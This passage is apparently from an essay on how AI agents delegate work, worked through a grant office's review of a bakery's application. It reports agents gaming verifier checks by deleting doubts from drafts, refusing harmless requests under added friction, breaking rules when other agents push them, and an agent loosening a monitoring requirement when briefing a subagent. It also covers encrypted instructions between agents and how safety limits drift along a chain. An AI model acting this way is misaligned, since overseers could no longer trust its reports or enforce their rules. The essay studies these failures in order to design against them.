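Other philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that high predictive accuracy doesn't make a system an expert, and that people have no obligation to rely on an accurate system. Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to a different critic in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, arguing that a system can be a source of authority without being an expert.

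The grant office can leave that question open, but it needs someone who can explain the verdict. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely because a competent colleague said so. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist hasn't seen the test results and can't answer questions about them. Lackey concludes that the oncologist has no proper basis for asserting the diagnosis as an expert. A grants officer who refuses the bakery because a model returned "Solvent: no" will be in the same position when the owner appeals.

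### What a delegate's track record leaves out

The 86% calculation assumes that the agent overrides at random, but the agent may have seen something that the delegate hasn't. Suppose the delegate sees only the accounts, and 30 of the 1,000 files also contain a lender's letter with important new information. The delegate gets 24 of those 30 wrong. If the agent overrides it on those 30 files and no others, it corrects 24 answers and changes six right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 95% to 96.8%. Even Grundmann would allow this, because the agent has evidence that the delegate lacks. The agent could also send the delegate the letter, if the city's privacy rules permit it.

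A delegate can be reliable on average but unreliable on a particular kind of file. The solvency model might be right 98% of the time for businesses with steady income and 68% for seasonal ones. If one applicant in ten is seasonal, the model's average accuracy is still 95%, but the relevant figure for a seasonal bakery is 68%.

Wang and Vemuri found differences at least this large. Their tool was right for 71% of papers whose neighbours were mostly in the same field, but for only 30% of papers whose neighbours were mostly in other fields. In the first group, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 81% when it could look up the neighbours' fields instead of using the tool. When it had the tool, it followed the tool's answer almost every time. In a second dataset, of Wikipedia articles, the lookup method beat the tool in the other group, where neighbours were mostly in different fields. A developer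 therefore can't assume that a delegate will have the same weak spots on a different set of cases.

The tool could also return a separate score to flag papers it was likely to misclassify, but in 83% of cases the same model requested only the prediction. These were small models, and larger ones may be more careful. Within the range tested, however, agreement with the tool rose with model size, from 60% to 98%.

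A delegate can also become unreliable after it has passed its tests, for example because someone has tampered with its data. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes tests of 14 models with a web search, a subagent and a program that runs code. When the researchers corrupted a tool's results, the agents adopted them, on average, more than a third of the time for each tool and 68% of the time for web search. They often did so on questions that they answered correctly without the tool.

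For some questions, nobody can establish a track record. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who observes that moral expertise has no independent check, so it is hard to tell who gets moral questions right. The same problem arises when the city decides how much one weak year should count against a business. A developer could compare a model's answers with past decisions, but this would only measure agreement with past officers, including any prejudice they had against certain neighbourhoods. Grundmann's argument also doesn't apply when two answers are equally reasonable.

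### Deliberate friction in a delegation chain

The risks grow when a delegate passes the question on. Tomašev and colleagues fear that agents with a broad zone of indifference, which carry out most requests without critical thought, will act as "unthinking routers" and pass misunderstandings along. Models also tend to agree with whoever is asking, so a delegate is less likely to challenge a request. The model at the end of the grant agent's chain receives only the request to "assess trading conditions at this address" and has no obvious reason to question it.

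Tomašev and colleagues propose "dynamic cognitive friction" as a remedy. An agent should notice when a request is permissible but ambiguous in context, and then challenge the delegator or ask a person to verify the request. The model in the example could ask what the assessment is for before it looks anything up.

Friction causes delays, and some agents will refuse harmless requests. Suppose three agents in a chain each independently stop to query 10% of files. About 271 of every 1,000 files (1 − 0.9³) will be stopped at least once. If only ten of the 1,000 contain a real problem, at least 261 will be delayed unnecessarily. Reviewing those at fifteen minutes each would take the officer about 65 hours. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many such queries start to approve them by default. They therefore want little friction for tasks with low stakes or little uncertainty,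 and more when uncertainty is high or something unexpected happens. They also expect competition to tempt agents to skip slow or expensive checks, so they propose making checks mandatory for some tasks, such as financial transactions.

The evidence that friction improves answers is mixed. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, telling agents to verify results made them adopt fewer corrupted ones from all three tools, and accuracy with correct results stayed largely the same. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that persistently misleading feedback can leave an agent worse off than no feedback, but that sceptical prompts helped only modestly. When agents queried a tool again to verify its answer, they often fell back on the answer they would have given without it, which is an improvement only if their own answer was better. It is more useful to ask someone who has the missing information,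 such as the officer who knows why the address is in the file.

### Five conditions for a full handoff

A full handoff is defensible if it meets five conditions. Developers should settle them before the agent is deployed, because an agent that decides each time whether to trust the delegate is back to judging the answer itself.

1. The domain is known. The developer can say which questions the delegate is meant to answer, and this question is one of them.
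2. There is independent evidence that the delegate is reliable in that domain. For a proof checker, this can come from its design. For a model, it has to come from tests that neither the model nor its vendor controls, and the error rate has to be low enough to justify the cost of the handoff.
3. The boundary of the domain is detectable. A simple check can recognise a question that falls outside it and send that question to the agent or a person.
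4. The result is reversible for long enough that someone could notice a mistake.
5. A named person answers for the result and receives the delegate's reasons, even if the agent doesn't weigh them.

The person accountable for a result may not be able to shut down the system that did the reasoning. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes an agent's principal from its owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. Ferreira wants every agent to have an identifiable owner with that power. If a vendor runs the solvency model, the city needs a contact at the vendor who can stop it and an officer who is accountable for the decision, regardless of who is legally liable.

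The table applies the conditions to three parts of the bakery's application, assuming that the city has tested its delegates on 200 old files.

| Condition | Headcount | Solvency | Weight of one weak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known domain | Payroll files in a standard format | Accounts of small businesses | The criteria don't settle the question |
| Independent evidence | Comparison with hand counts | Good overall, but thin for seasonal businesses | No correct answers to test against |
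| Detectable boundary | The program rejects other formats | Partly, through a list of warning signs | None |
| Reversible result | Until the officer signs | Until the officer signs | Until the officer signs |
| Named person | The officer, who can recount | The officer, if the finding comes with reasons | The officer |
| Full handoff? | Yes | Only for ordinary files | No |

The agent can hand the headcount to the program once the city has decided whether apprentices and part-time staff count as employees. If the program lists the people it counted, the officer can check a disputed figure within minutes.

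Solvency is harder because the tests cover unusual businesses poorly. If 20 of the 200 old files came from seasonal businesses and the specialist model got all 20 right, its true error rate on such files could still be as high as about 14%, at a 95% confidence level. The city can reasonably hand over the question for businesses with steady income and ordinary bank loans, and use a simple check to pick out files that mention a seasonal trade or a loan from a relative. The bakery has both, so the agent should treat the specialist's finding as a second opinion and weigh it against the rest of the file.

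The officer still decides how to weigh a weak year, unless the city sets a rule in advance. For example, the city could decide that a loss in one year doesn't count against an applicant who made a larger profit in the other. The agent could then leave the comparison to a calculator, because the people who wrote the rule would already have made the value judgment.

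## Arrangements that keep the agent's own judgment in use

To treat the specialist's solvency finding as a second opinion, the agent needs permission to disagree and must know what the other system looked at and why it reached its answer. Developers can arrange this by having the agent consult a stronger model, submit its draft to outside checks, collect evidence from subagents, write programs that call other models, or do the whole job itself with written procedures.

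In *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, Lehrburger (2026) tried three of these designs on work much like the grant office's. An agent had to approve, deny, send to a supervisor or refer to the fraud unit each of ten invented car insurance claims, using a manual of about 12,000 tokens. Sonnet 5, a mid-sized Anthropic model, decided all ten correctly in both trials when it worked alone at medium effort with the whole manual in its context. This cost about 5 cents per claim.

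Ten claims and two trials are too few to distinguish designs whose scores differ by only a claim or two. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, got seven claims right in one trial and four in the next, although nothing had changed. Lehrburger recommends around fifty cases and at least five trials before a production decision. The errors are more informative than the scores because he traced several of them to a cause.

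### Consulting a stronger model

In the advisor design, the working agent keeps the task from start to finish and asks a stronger model for help at hard points. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documents a version that developers can switch on for Claude models. In the grant case it would work as follows:

1. The agent reads the bakery's file, adds up the accounts and can't decide how to interpret the weak year.
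2. It calls the advisor with an empty request. Anthropic's server forwards the agent's whole transcript, including its instructions, the documents, the tool results and whatever it has written so far.
3. The advisor, which has no tools, thinks and writes its advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens. The server discards the thinking and returns only the advice.
4. The agent reads the advice, continues its work and writes the recommendation.

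The server ignores anything the agent puts in the request, so the agent can frame a question only by writing it into the transcript before the call. The advisor may still respond to a different problem. It receives the bakery's address along with everything else. Without tools, it can offer better reasoning but no new facts.

When the advisor is one of the newest Opus models, the agent can read the advice, but the developer receives it only in encrypted form. The officer would see the recommendation but not the advice that shaped it. A developer who wants readable advice can choose an older advisor, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

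Anthropic suggests instructing the agent to give the advice "serious weight". The agent may depart from it if a step fails in practice or a primary source contradicts a specific claim. If the agent's evidence points one way and the advice another, it should raise the conflict with the advisor in a further call instead of silently switching. These rules suit programming, where a bad step often produces an error. An agent that accepts a mistaken view of a bakery's solvency gets no such error, so its only grounds for disagreement are documents that the advisor has already read. For its programming agent Claude Code, Anthropic describes the advisor's output as guidance that Claude "applies before continuing", with no mention of weighing it.

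The reported gains depend on how weak the working agent is. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that an Opus 4.6 advisor raised Haiku 4.5's score from 19.7% to 41.2% on a test of finding obscure information online. Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher with the advisor on a set of programming problems, and cost 11.9% less per task. The Sonnet comparison doesn't isolate the advisor's effect, because Sonnet used extended thinking when it worked alone but had thinking turned off and special instructions when it worked with the advisor.

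In the insurance experiment, Haiku got seven and four claims right in two trials alone, and nine and seven in two trials with an Opus 5 advisor. Sonnet at low effort got nine and eight right alone, and eight in both trials with the advisor. Lehrburger found that the agents got claims right when they consulted the advisor, and made their mistakes on borderline cases that they decided without asking. Haiku with an advisor cost about 11 cents per claim, more than twice as much as Sonnet at medium effort, which made no mistakes.

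An agent that can't tell which files are hard will ask for help on the wrong ones. Lehrburger therefore suggests using an easy-to-check signal, such as the size of the payout, to decide when the agent consults an advisor. The grant office could use its list of warning signs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 files are hard, and on those the agent is right 60% of the time and the advisor 90%. If the agent asks about 30 of the hard files and follows the advice, it makes nine more correct decisions (30 × 0.3). If a rule makes it ask about 80 of them, it makes 24 more.

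Timing also matters, because an advisor consulted too early sees only part of the relevant material. Anthropic tested a reminder that made most agents call the advisor at their second step. On tasks where agents would normally have waited until the seventh step or later, performance was three to four percentage points lower with the reminder.

A weak agent may follow every piece of advice, which amounts to a full handoff at the points where judgment matters. In that case, the city should apply the conditions for a full handoff, and the officer shouldn't count agreement between the two models as two separate opinions.

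### Submitting a draft to outside verifiers

The agent can propose an answer and have other systems look for faults in it, instead of asking them for advice. In 2024, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed this approach for planning problems and called it LLM-Modulo. They argued that language models can't plan reliably on their own but are good at suggesting candidate plans. A model suggests a plan, critics check it, and the model uses their objections to try again. "Hard" critics are programs that test correctness, for example whether two steps need the same machine at the same time. Any guarantee comes from these critics and covers only what they test. "Soft" critics judge qualities such as style, and may be language models themselves.

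Anthropic now counts pairing a generator with a verifier among the most widely deployed multi-agent designs. In the grant office, the agent would send out a draft recommendation with its reasons. One program would check that the headcount matches the payroll, and another that every figure in the draft appears in the accounts. A language model could check that the draft discusses all four criteria. Each verifier would either accept the draft or return a specific objection, such as "the draft omits the tax bill on page 3". The agent would use its own judgment to write and revise the draft, but it couldn't overrule a verifier.

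The value of an acceptance depends on the difficulty of the file. Let p be the probability that a draft is right and f the share of wrong drafts that the verifiers let through. If they accept every correct draft and each new draft is an independent attempt, the share of accepted drafts that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

On an ordinary file with p = 0.7 and f = 0.2, this comes to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.06), or 92%. On a hard file with p = 0.2, it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.16), or 56%. The hard file takes 2.8 attempts on average, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary one. An acceptance after several rejections should therefore be trusted less than one at the first attempt, and the officer should see how many attempts the agent made.

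Real attempts aren't independent, because the agent responds to the objections. It may correct the error, or it may reword the draft until the objection goes away. Suppose a verifier requires a figure for every reason, and the agent doubts that the owner will hire anyone, because the plan is vague. The agent has no figure for vagueness, so the easiest way to pass is to delete the doubt. The draft then passes every check but no longer contains the agent's actual judgment.

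The loop can also repeat without ever producing an acceptable draft. Anthropic recommends limiting the number of attempts, after which the system asks a person or returns the best draft with its caveats. For the grant office, those caveats should include any objection that the agent considers mistaken, so that the officer can decide who is right. Anthropic also warns that the design assumes that checking an answer is a different skill from producing it. That is true for the headcount but hardly for the job promise. Likewise, a program can confirm that the draft doesn't mention the neighbourhood, but not that the neighbourhood didn't influence it.

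### Subagents that return evidence and reasons

An orchestrator can give parts of the file to subagents and still make the decision itself. According to Anthropic's 2025 post on its Research system, the lead agent saved its plan outside its context so that it wouldn't lose the plan when the context filled up. It then started three to five subagents in parallel. Each searched, judged its results and sent back findings. The lead agent combined these and decided whether it needed more. It then passed its report to a separate agent that matched each claim with a source.

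Each subagent has its own context, so the orchestrator receives only what the subagents return. This is called context isolation. Suppose a subagent reads 60,000 tokens of bank statements and reports its findings in 500. The orchestrator's context stays short, which leaves room for the rest of the file and avoids the accuracy loss that comes with a long context. But the orchestrator doesn't see the statements themselves. If the report doesn't mention a debt, the orchestrator can't tell whether the subagent overlooked it or decided it didn't matter.

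The same separation therefore produces both the benefit and the risk. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in agents that summarise their own history to save space. An agent that drops an important constraint from the summary gets no signal of the error, builds later steps on it and can't recover once the original is gone. A grant office can make recovery possible by storing each subagent's full transcript for the agent or the officer to consult.

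How much the orchestrator can weigh depends on what it asks the subagent to return. A more useful answer than "Solvent: yes" would be:

- **Finding:** probably solvent.
- **Evidence:** 9,000 euros in cash and an agreed overdraft of 10,000, against 14,000 in debts due within twelve months.
- **Main assumption:** the brother won't ask for his 15,000 euros this year.
- **Missing:** the file contains no repayment date for that loan.

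The orchestrator can now see that the finding depends on whether the brother wants his money back. If he does, the bakery owes 29,000 euros and has 19,000 available. The orchestrator can ask for the loan agreement or reject the finding, without reading the accounts again. The listed reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer, but the orchestrator can still check the figures and the gap in the file.

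An orchestrator needs the rules for judging evidence as well as the evidence itself. In the insurance experiment, five Haiku subagents gathered facts about each claim and a single call to Sonnet decided it. This was one of the cheapest arrangements, at about 2 cents per claim, and it got nine of the ten claims right in both trials. Both times it wrongly denied the same claim, for a crash in which an unauthorised person had been driving. The subagents had reported that the driver was the policyholder's son and lived at home. The manual makes an exception for such cases, but Sonnet had only a condensed list of rules, which included the exclusion for unauthorised drivers and left out the exception. Lehrburger notes that adding the missing clause would fix this claim, but that the manual contains dozens of similar exceptions.

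Subagents can also miss connections between their parts of the task. If the one studying the job promise finds that the owner will close every winter, the one studying solvency needs that information. Anthropic points out that such a discovery has to go through the orchestrator, which must recognise that it matters. In the 2025 Research system, the lead agent couldn't redirect subagents while they were running.

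The opposite failure is an orchestrator that does most of the reasoning itself instead of dividing the work in a way that someone can check. Zhu and colleagues call this "pseudo-orchestration." In their framework, a model first writes a plan that shows which tasks depend on which, and ordinary software then runs the tasks in an order that respects those dependencies. A developer can inspect the plan before any subagent starts.

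### Recursive language models

Some files are too long for any single context. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep the long text out of the model's context and let the model examine it by writing programs. Take an applicant who submits three years of bank transactions:

1. Software loads the transactions into a programming environment as a variable, a named piece of stored data. The main model, called the root, receives only a description, such as the length of the text and its first few lines.
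2. The root writes a short program that cuts the text into weeks and asks another model, for each week, which payments look like repayments of private loans.
3. The environment runs the program and stores the answers in new variables. It shows the root only the beginning of whatever the program prints.
4. The root writes further programs, for example to add up the repayments and list the largest, until it marks a variable or a text of its own as the final answer.

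An ordinary orchestrator has to write out each request to a subagent, while the root can send one request thousands of times in a loop, so it can have a model read every line of a very long text.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls. On OOLONG, a test in which the answer depends on almost every line of the input, GPT-5 alone scored 44.0 and the recursive system scored 56.0. On a harder version that requires comparing pairs of entries, the score rose from 0.1 to 58.0. On questions about a collection of 1,000 documents, too large for GPT-5's context, the recursive system scored 91.3.

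When the root model couldn't call other models, the system still scored 88.0 on the document collection, so most of the gain there came from keeping the text in a variable rather than from delegation. On OOLONG, however, its score fell to 36.0, below that of GPT-5 alone, because each line needed a judgment that simple code couldn't make. These results support delegating the reading of individual transactions, but not a search that a short program could do.

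How the root divides a problem can matter more than the calls themselves. On a set of long problems with interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive model, but its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to split the problems, both scores rose above those of the model alone, and the overall score reached 65.6%. A city that used this design should therefore write down how to divide a ledger rather than leave that to the root.

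The root may also leave the final judgment to another model. In one of the example programs in its instructions, another model writes the final answer from a set of summaries, and the root returns the variable that contains this answer without having to read it. If this happened in the grant office, the agent would appear to have directed the whole analysis but would be passing on a verdict it had never seen. The developer can prevent this by making the root print the flagged transactions and write the recommendation itself.

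*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter form of isolation, in which the model's input contains only the context of its current subproblem. The complete sequence still exists, so a person could read steps that are no longer in that input.

Costs are hard to predict. On OOLONG, the recursive system cost an average of 43 cents per question, compared with 14 cents for GPT-5 alone, partly because the system had trouble finding an answer in a few runs. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, made thousands of calls for basic tasks until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its instructions. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other open models, also reports redundant calls, long delays and sharp increases in token use. A grant office that used this design would need a firm limit on the number of calls, but it wouldn't need the design for the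 bakery's short summary accounts.

### One agent with written procedures

The remaining design uses a single agent and no other models. The agent has the city's criteria, a few tools such as a calculator and a register search, and written procedures it can load when needed. When it sees that the bakery's income is seasonal, it opens the procedure for seasonal businesses, which might include comparing each month with the same month a year earlier and checking whether the overdraft covers the winter. The agent applies these steps to the accounts and does all the weighing in one context.

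The people who wrote the procedure did part of the reasoning in advance, so the agent still relies on others. But the officer can read exactly what they wrote, and the city can correct it for all future applicants.

This works only if the agent opens the right page. In the insurance experiment, Lehrburger took the manual out of Sonnet's context and gave the agent a tool for reading individual sections. The agent got nine claims right in each trial, instead of ten, and missed a different claim each time. Lehrburger explains that the agent sees only the sections it chooses to fetch, so it may decide a borderline case from a partial reading. Using the tool cost about 2.1 cents per claim, barely less than the cost of about 2.2 cents for keeping the whole manual in context and reusing the stored text between claims. The grant criteria are far shorter than that manual, so the agent should keep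 all of them in context and load only the detailed guidance.

Better software around a single agent can greatly improve its performance. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which the software company LangChain raised a model's completion rate on a set of command-line tasks from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing only the software around it. The experiments didn't test whether subagents would have done better, but they give developers a reason to improve the existing agent before adding others.

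A single agent has no second view to correct its mistakes, and a long file can still overload its context. It also isn't isolated from forbidden information. If the agent reads the address to confirm that the business exists, the address remains in its context while it assesses solvency. The city can prevent this without another model by having an ordinary program compare the address with the company register and give the agent only the result, "address confirmed".

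### Comparing the designs

The cost figures for the insurance claims come from Lehrburger, and those for recursive models come from Zhang and colleagues. The two sets of figures describe different tasks, so only the insurance figures allow a rough comparison.

| Design | Who frames the question | Who can reject the answer | What reasoning remains visible | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
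| Advisor | Mostly the advisor, from the transcript | The agent | The agent's own work, and the advice if it isn't encrypted | 5 to 13 cents per claim | The agent doesn't ask on hard files, or always obeys |
| Outside verifiers | The agent for the draft, the developer for the checks | The verifiers, then the officer | Every draft and objection, if the system stores them | One round of checks per attempt | The agent rewrites the draft to pass, or the checks are too vague |
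| Subagents with evidence | The orchestrator | The orchestrator, if it has the evidence and the full rules | The reports, and the subagents' steps only if someone stores them | About 2 cents per claim with small subagents | A report or a condensed rule leaves out something important |
| Recursive language model | The root, through its programs | The root, if it reads the answers | The programs and short extracts of their output | 43 cents per OOLONG question, against 14 for GPT-5 alone | A bad division of the text, runaway calls or an unread final answer |
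| One agent with procedures | The agent and the authors of the procedures | The agent | All the reasoning that the agent writes down, in one transcript | About 2 cents per claim | The agent doesn't open the right procedure |

Developers can combine these designs, which makes sense for the bakery. One agent reads the file with all the criteria in its context, and programs check the headcount and the figures in its draft. The warning signs in the accounts trigger a request to the solvency specialist. The specialist receives the accounts and the loan details but not the address, and it must return its evidence and assumptions with its answer. The agent weighs that answer and writes the recommendation, and the officer receives both the specialist's answer and the recommendation.

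## Briefing the other system without losing the limits

The solvency specialist starts with only the agent's briefing, which contains the question, the documents and any instructions about how to answer. Some of those instructions are limits, such as the ban on using the applicant's neighbourhood. A vague briefing can lead the specialist to answer the wrong question, and one that drops or softens a limit can produce an answer the city isn't allowed to use.

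### What a briefing has to contain

The lead agent in Anthropic's Research system at first gave its subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

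The grant agent has to add more to its briefing, because its delegates can break the city's rules as well as waste effort. A poor briefing to the specialist would be, "Check whether this bakery is in good financial health. Here is the file." The table shows each part of a better one.

| Part | Good briefing | What the poor briefing permits |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Can the bakery pay its debts as they fall due over the next twelve months?" | The specialist judges growth or profit instead of solvency |
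| Purpose | "The city is considering a grant of 20,000 euros for an oven. An officer must explain any refusal to the owner." | It applies the standards of a bank that wants its money back |
| Criteria | "Count the agreed overdraft, and say what happens if the bank cancels it. Report a loss-making year, but leave its weight to the officer." | It treats one weak year as decisive |
| Hard limits | "City rule, in full: 'The applicant's neighbourhood must not influence the decision.' This applies to your finding." | It lowers its sales forecast because of the street |
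| Authority | "You may read the attached accounts and loan details and search the insolvency register. Do not contact anyone or pass this question on." | It writes to the owner's brother or sends the accounts to another model |
| Evidence to return | "Give your finding, the figures with page numbers, your main assumption and any fact that would reverse the finding." | It returns "No" |
| When to stop and ask | "If the finding depends on a document you don't have, stop and name the document." | It guesses when the brother wants his money back |

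A specialist could do everything in the last column and still be following the poor briefing. The good briefing quotes the neighbourhood rule even though the agent has withheld the address, because a rent payment in the accounts may include the street name.

Developers sometimes focus on giving the other system a role, such as "You are an experienced accountant." *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable effect of explicit roles on failures in debates between agents. Giving the agents a way to retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining facts. The study tested debates rather than handoffs and used only open-weight models, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the right documents matter more than an assigned role.

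### How often agents depart from their instructions

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for failures in what users report. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They drafted categories from 120 posts that described a failure, then had a language model search larger samples for anything missing, ending with 23 categories. A language-model classifier then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts.

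In 13.0% of these failures, the agent ignored an explicit instruction, and in 11.5% it departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. It worked outside the task in 7.5% and took a consequential step without asking in 4.2%. Only 42 cases (0.6%) involved an agent that exceeded its authority when it delegated to subagents, for example by giving them excessive permissions.

These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. People choose what to post, and the communities are mostly about programming. When Mittal and colleagues compared the classifier with human judgments on 95 posts, 95% of its labels were right, but it missed about a third of the failures. Users also can't report failures they never noticed, which matters especially for briefings between agents.

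A survey of 73 experienced users confirmed that the Reddit figures are a poor guide to frequency. Each participant read scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had experienced such a failure, so only 14 to 17 people rated each category. The ranking of failures by experience had almost no correlation with their ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). Participants also expected the more severe failures to be harder to notice, and they rated excessive delegation to subagents as both severe and hard to notice. The 42 cases may therefore be a small part of the real number.

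Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, worked from the systems' own records. Experts helped to analyse 150 traces, which are complete records of runs, and sorted the failures into 14 types. The annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then helped to label more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. The types fall into three categories:

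- **System design:** for example, an agent disobeys its task or role specification, or has no rule for when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents:** for example, an agent drifts off the task or ignores what another agent told it.
- **Verification:** nobody checks the result, or the check is incomplete or wrong.

The traces come from older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so any rates calculated from them are out of date. The categories have held up better. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies them to more than 1,600 failed runs of newer systems. The most common errors were ignoring another agent's input and checking a result incorrectly. A better briefing won't prevent an agent from ignoring the answer it gets back.

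The taxonomy also assumes that all the agents work for the same party. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends it to agents with different principals, where an act can be faithful to one principal and a failure for another. If the city rents its solvency model from a vendor, the vendor may have instructed the model to keep its method secret. From the vendor's point of view, the model would be right to withhold its reasons, but the officer would have nothing to tell the bakery's owner. The agent can't resolve this conflict in a briefing, so the city has to address it in its contract with the vendor.

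### How limits weaken along a chain

A limit can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. Suppose the agent condenses the neighbourhood rule and tells the specialist to "focus on the finances rather than the location". The specialist asks a third model to "concentrate on financial factors", and that model asks a fourth for "financial factors affecting this bakery, including local demand". Each version is a fair summary of the one before, but the last could lead the fourth model to do what the rule forbids.

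*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this constraint drift. In its programming example, "do not delete outside auth" (the folder with the login code) becomes "clean up irrelevant files". Permissions can widen in the same way, for example from inspecting a system to changing its settings.

Small losses add up quickly. If each handoff preserves a limit with probability 0.95, and a lost limit never comes back, the chance that it survives four handoffs is

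0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

so the last delegate works without the rule in about 185 of every 1,000 files. After ten handoffs, the limit survives 60% of the time. To keep it in 99% of files over four handoffs, each one would have to preserve it with a probability of about 0.9975. A briefing also usually carries several limits. If there are five, and the losses are independent, all five survive four handoffs only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

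The 0.95 is invented, but *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) gives a comparable estimate based on the traces that Cemri and colleagues labelled. The labels show whether a run contained a failure, though not at which handoff. The estimate therefore assumes that every briefing goes wrong independently with the same probability q, so that a run with h handoffs contains at least one failure with probability

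1 − (1 − q)^h

On this assumption, between 94.4% and 97.7% of briefings succeed, depending on which types of failure count. Over four handoffs, the chance that all four succeed is between 79% and 91%. These figures are little more than order-of-magnitude estimates. They cover every kind of misalignment, not only lost limits, and they leave out 597 of the 1,642 traces because most of those logs don't show when one agent stops and another starts.

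The independence assumption is also doubtful. A short, concrete limit such as "do not contact the owner" probably survives most summaries, while an abstract one may be lost in the first. A developer who measures the average survival rate could miss that one important rule almost never gets through.

In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) planted an exact string, such as the name of a data source, in a team of agents and measured how far it travelled. With the best of four fairly small models, it covered 94.0% of the distance through the team on average, and with the weakest 62.6%. The arrangement of the agents accounted for between 7% and 40% of the variation. Losses were greatest where several branches met, because an agent that had to reconcile conflicting inputs tended to discard a constraint that only one branch had passed on. In the grant office, one subagent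 might report that a document is confidential while two others quote from it, and the agent that merges their reports could easily drop the restriction and quote from it too.

More capable models have the same problem. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had loosened a monitoring requirement when it briefed a subagent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

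Developers can find such changes only if they can read the briefings. The Decoder's *OpenAI Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that since early June 2026, OpenAI's programming tool Codex has encrypted the instructions its main agent sends to subagents. The session history shows an unreadable string in place of the task. A user has asked OpenAI to store a readable copy on the developer's own machine, which would at least let developers compare the instructions with the original rule.

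### Copying limits or enforcing them

The simplest remedy is to copy every limit word for word. Ordinary software should attach the city's text to each briefing, because a model asked to repeat a rule may still shorten it. Copying adds a few tokens to each handoff and also works for rules that no program could test.

A quotation can still be unclear to a delegate that sees only part of the task. A model that assesses local demand may treat "must not influence the decision" as irrelevant, since it isn't making a decision. The agent should keep the original sentence and explain how it applies to the delegate's question, as the good briefing does.

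An agent may break a limit even when it receives it intact. Mazumder and colleagues also gave agents a rule in their own instructions and had other agents suggest, with increasing force, that they break it. The agents given the rule broke it in 0.9% to 10.1% of their turns, depending on the model. If four delegates can all read the neighbourhood rule and each breaks it in 2% of files, at least one breaks it in about 8% of files.

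Li and colleagues want software outside the models to enforce the most important limits. Their design works roughly as follows:

1. Someone writes the rule together with a program that tests for violations. The software stores both as a signed record, with a version number, a scope and an expiry date.
2. Before an agent takes a critical action, such as sending data or deleting a file, it submits the action as a proposal.
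3. The software works out what the action would do. It checks that the agent is working from the current rules and has the authority to act, that the data may go where the agent wants to send it, and that the rule's own test passes.
4. The software then runs or blocks the action and records why.

In this design, a limit no longer depends on a delegate's summary, and even an agent that never received the rule can't break it. Li and colleagues show that the protection holds if every critical action goes through the check and each test correctly captures its rule. They present the procedure as an illustration, not a finished verifier. The second condition is hard to meet. The grant office's software can block any message containing the bakery's address and any search for local crime reports, but it can't detect that a delegate has inferred the neighbourhood from a low rent and lowered the sales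 forecast.

Where the software checks also matters. Li and colleagues replayed records from AgentLeak, a test of privacy in multi-agent systems, and found that filtering the final output could make the answer look safe while private data remained exposed in the internal messages. A check on the officer's copy of the recommendation would similarly miss an address that one subagent had sent to another.

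In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, changes to the agent's instructions were the most common long-term remedy, at 36%. People who had experienced a failure leaned towards better instructions and manual checks, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest restricting permissions. Experience may have taught the first group what is practical, but instructions are also easier to change. The grant office should enforce in software any limit that a program can test, such as who receives the address and whom a delegate may contact, and quote the remaining limits in full.

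### Learning the task or learning what gets approved

A delegate can receive every limit and still pursue the wrong goal. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) explains this by distinguishing two uses of language. Cybernetic language steers action, as in "Refuse the grant." Epistemic language conveys an understanding the listener can check, as in "The bakery owes 29,000 euros this year and has 19,000 available." Problems start when a sentence is phrased as an explanation but functions to get approval.

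Lumbroso applies the distinction in both directions. On the "briefing leg", the principal gives the agent the problem and the reasons for the request. An agent that receives only an order can't tell which departures from its wording would serve the purpose and which would defeat it. On the "accounting leg", the agent reports its choices with reasons that someone else can examine.

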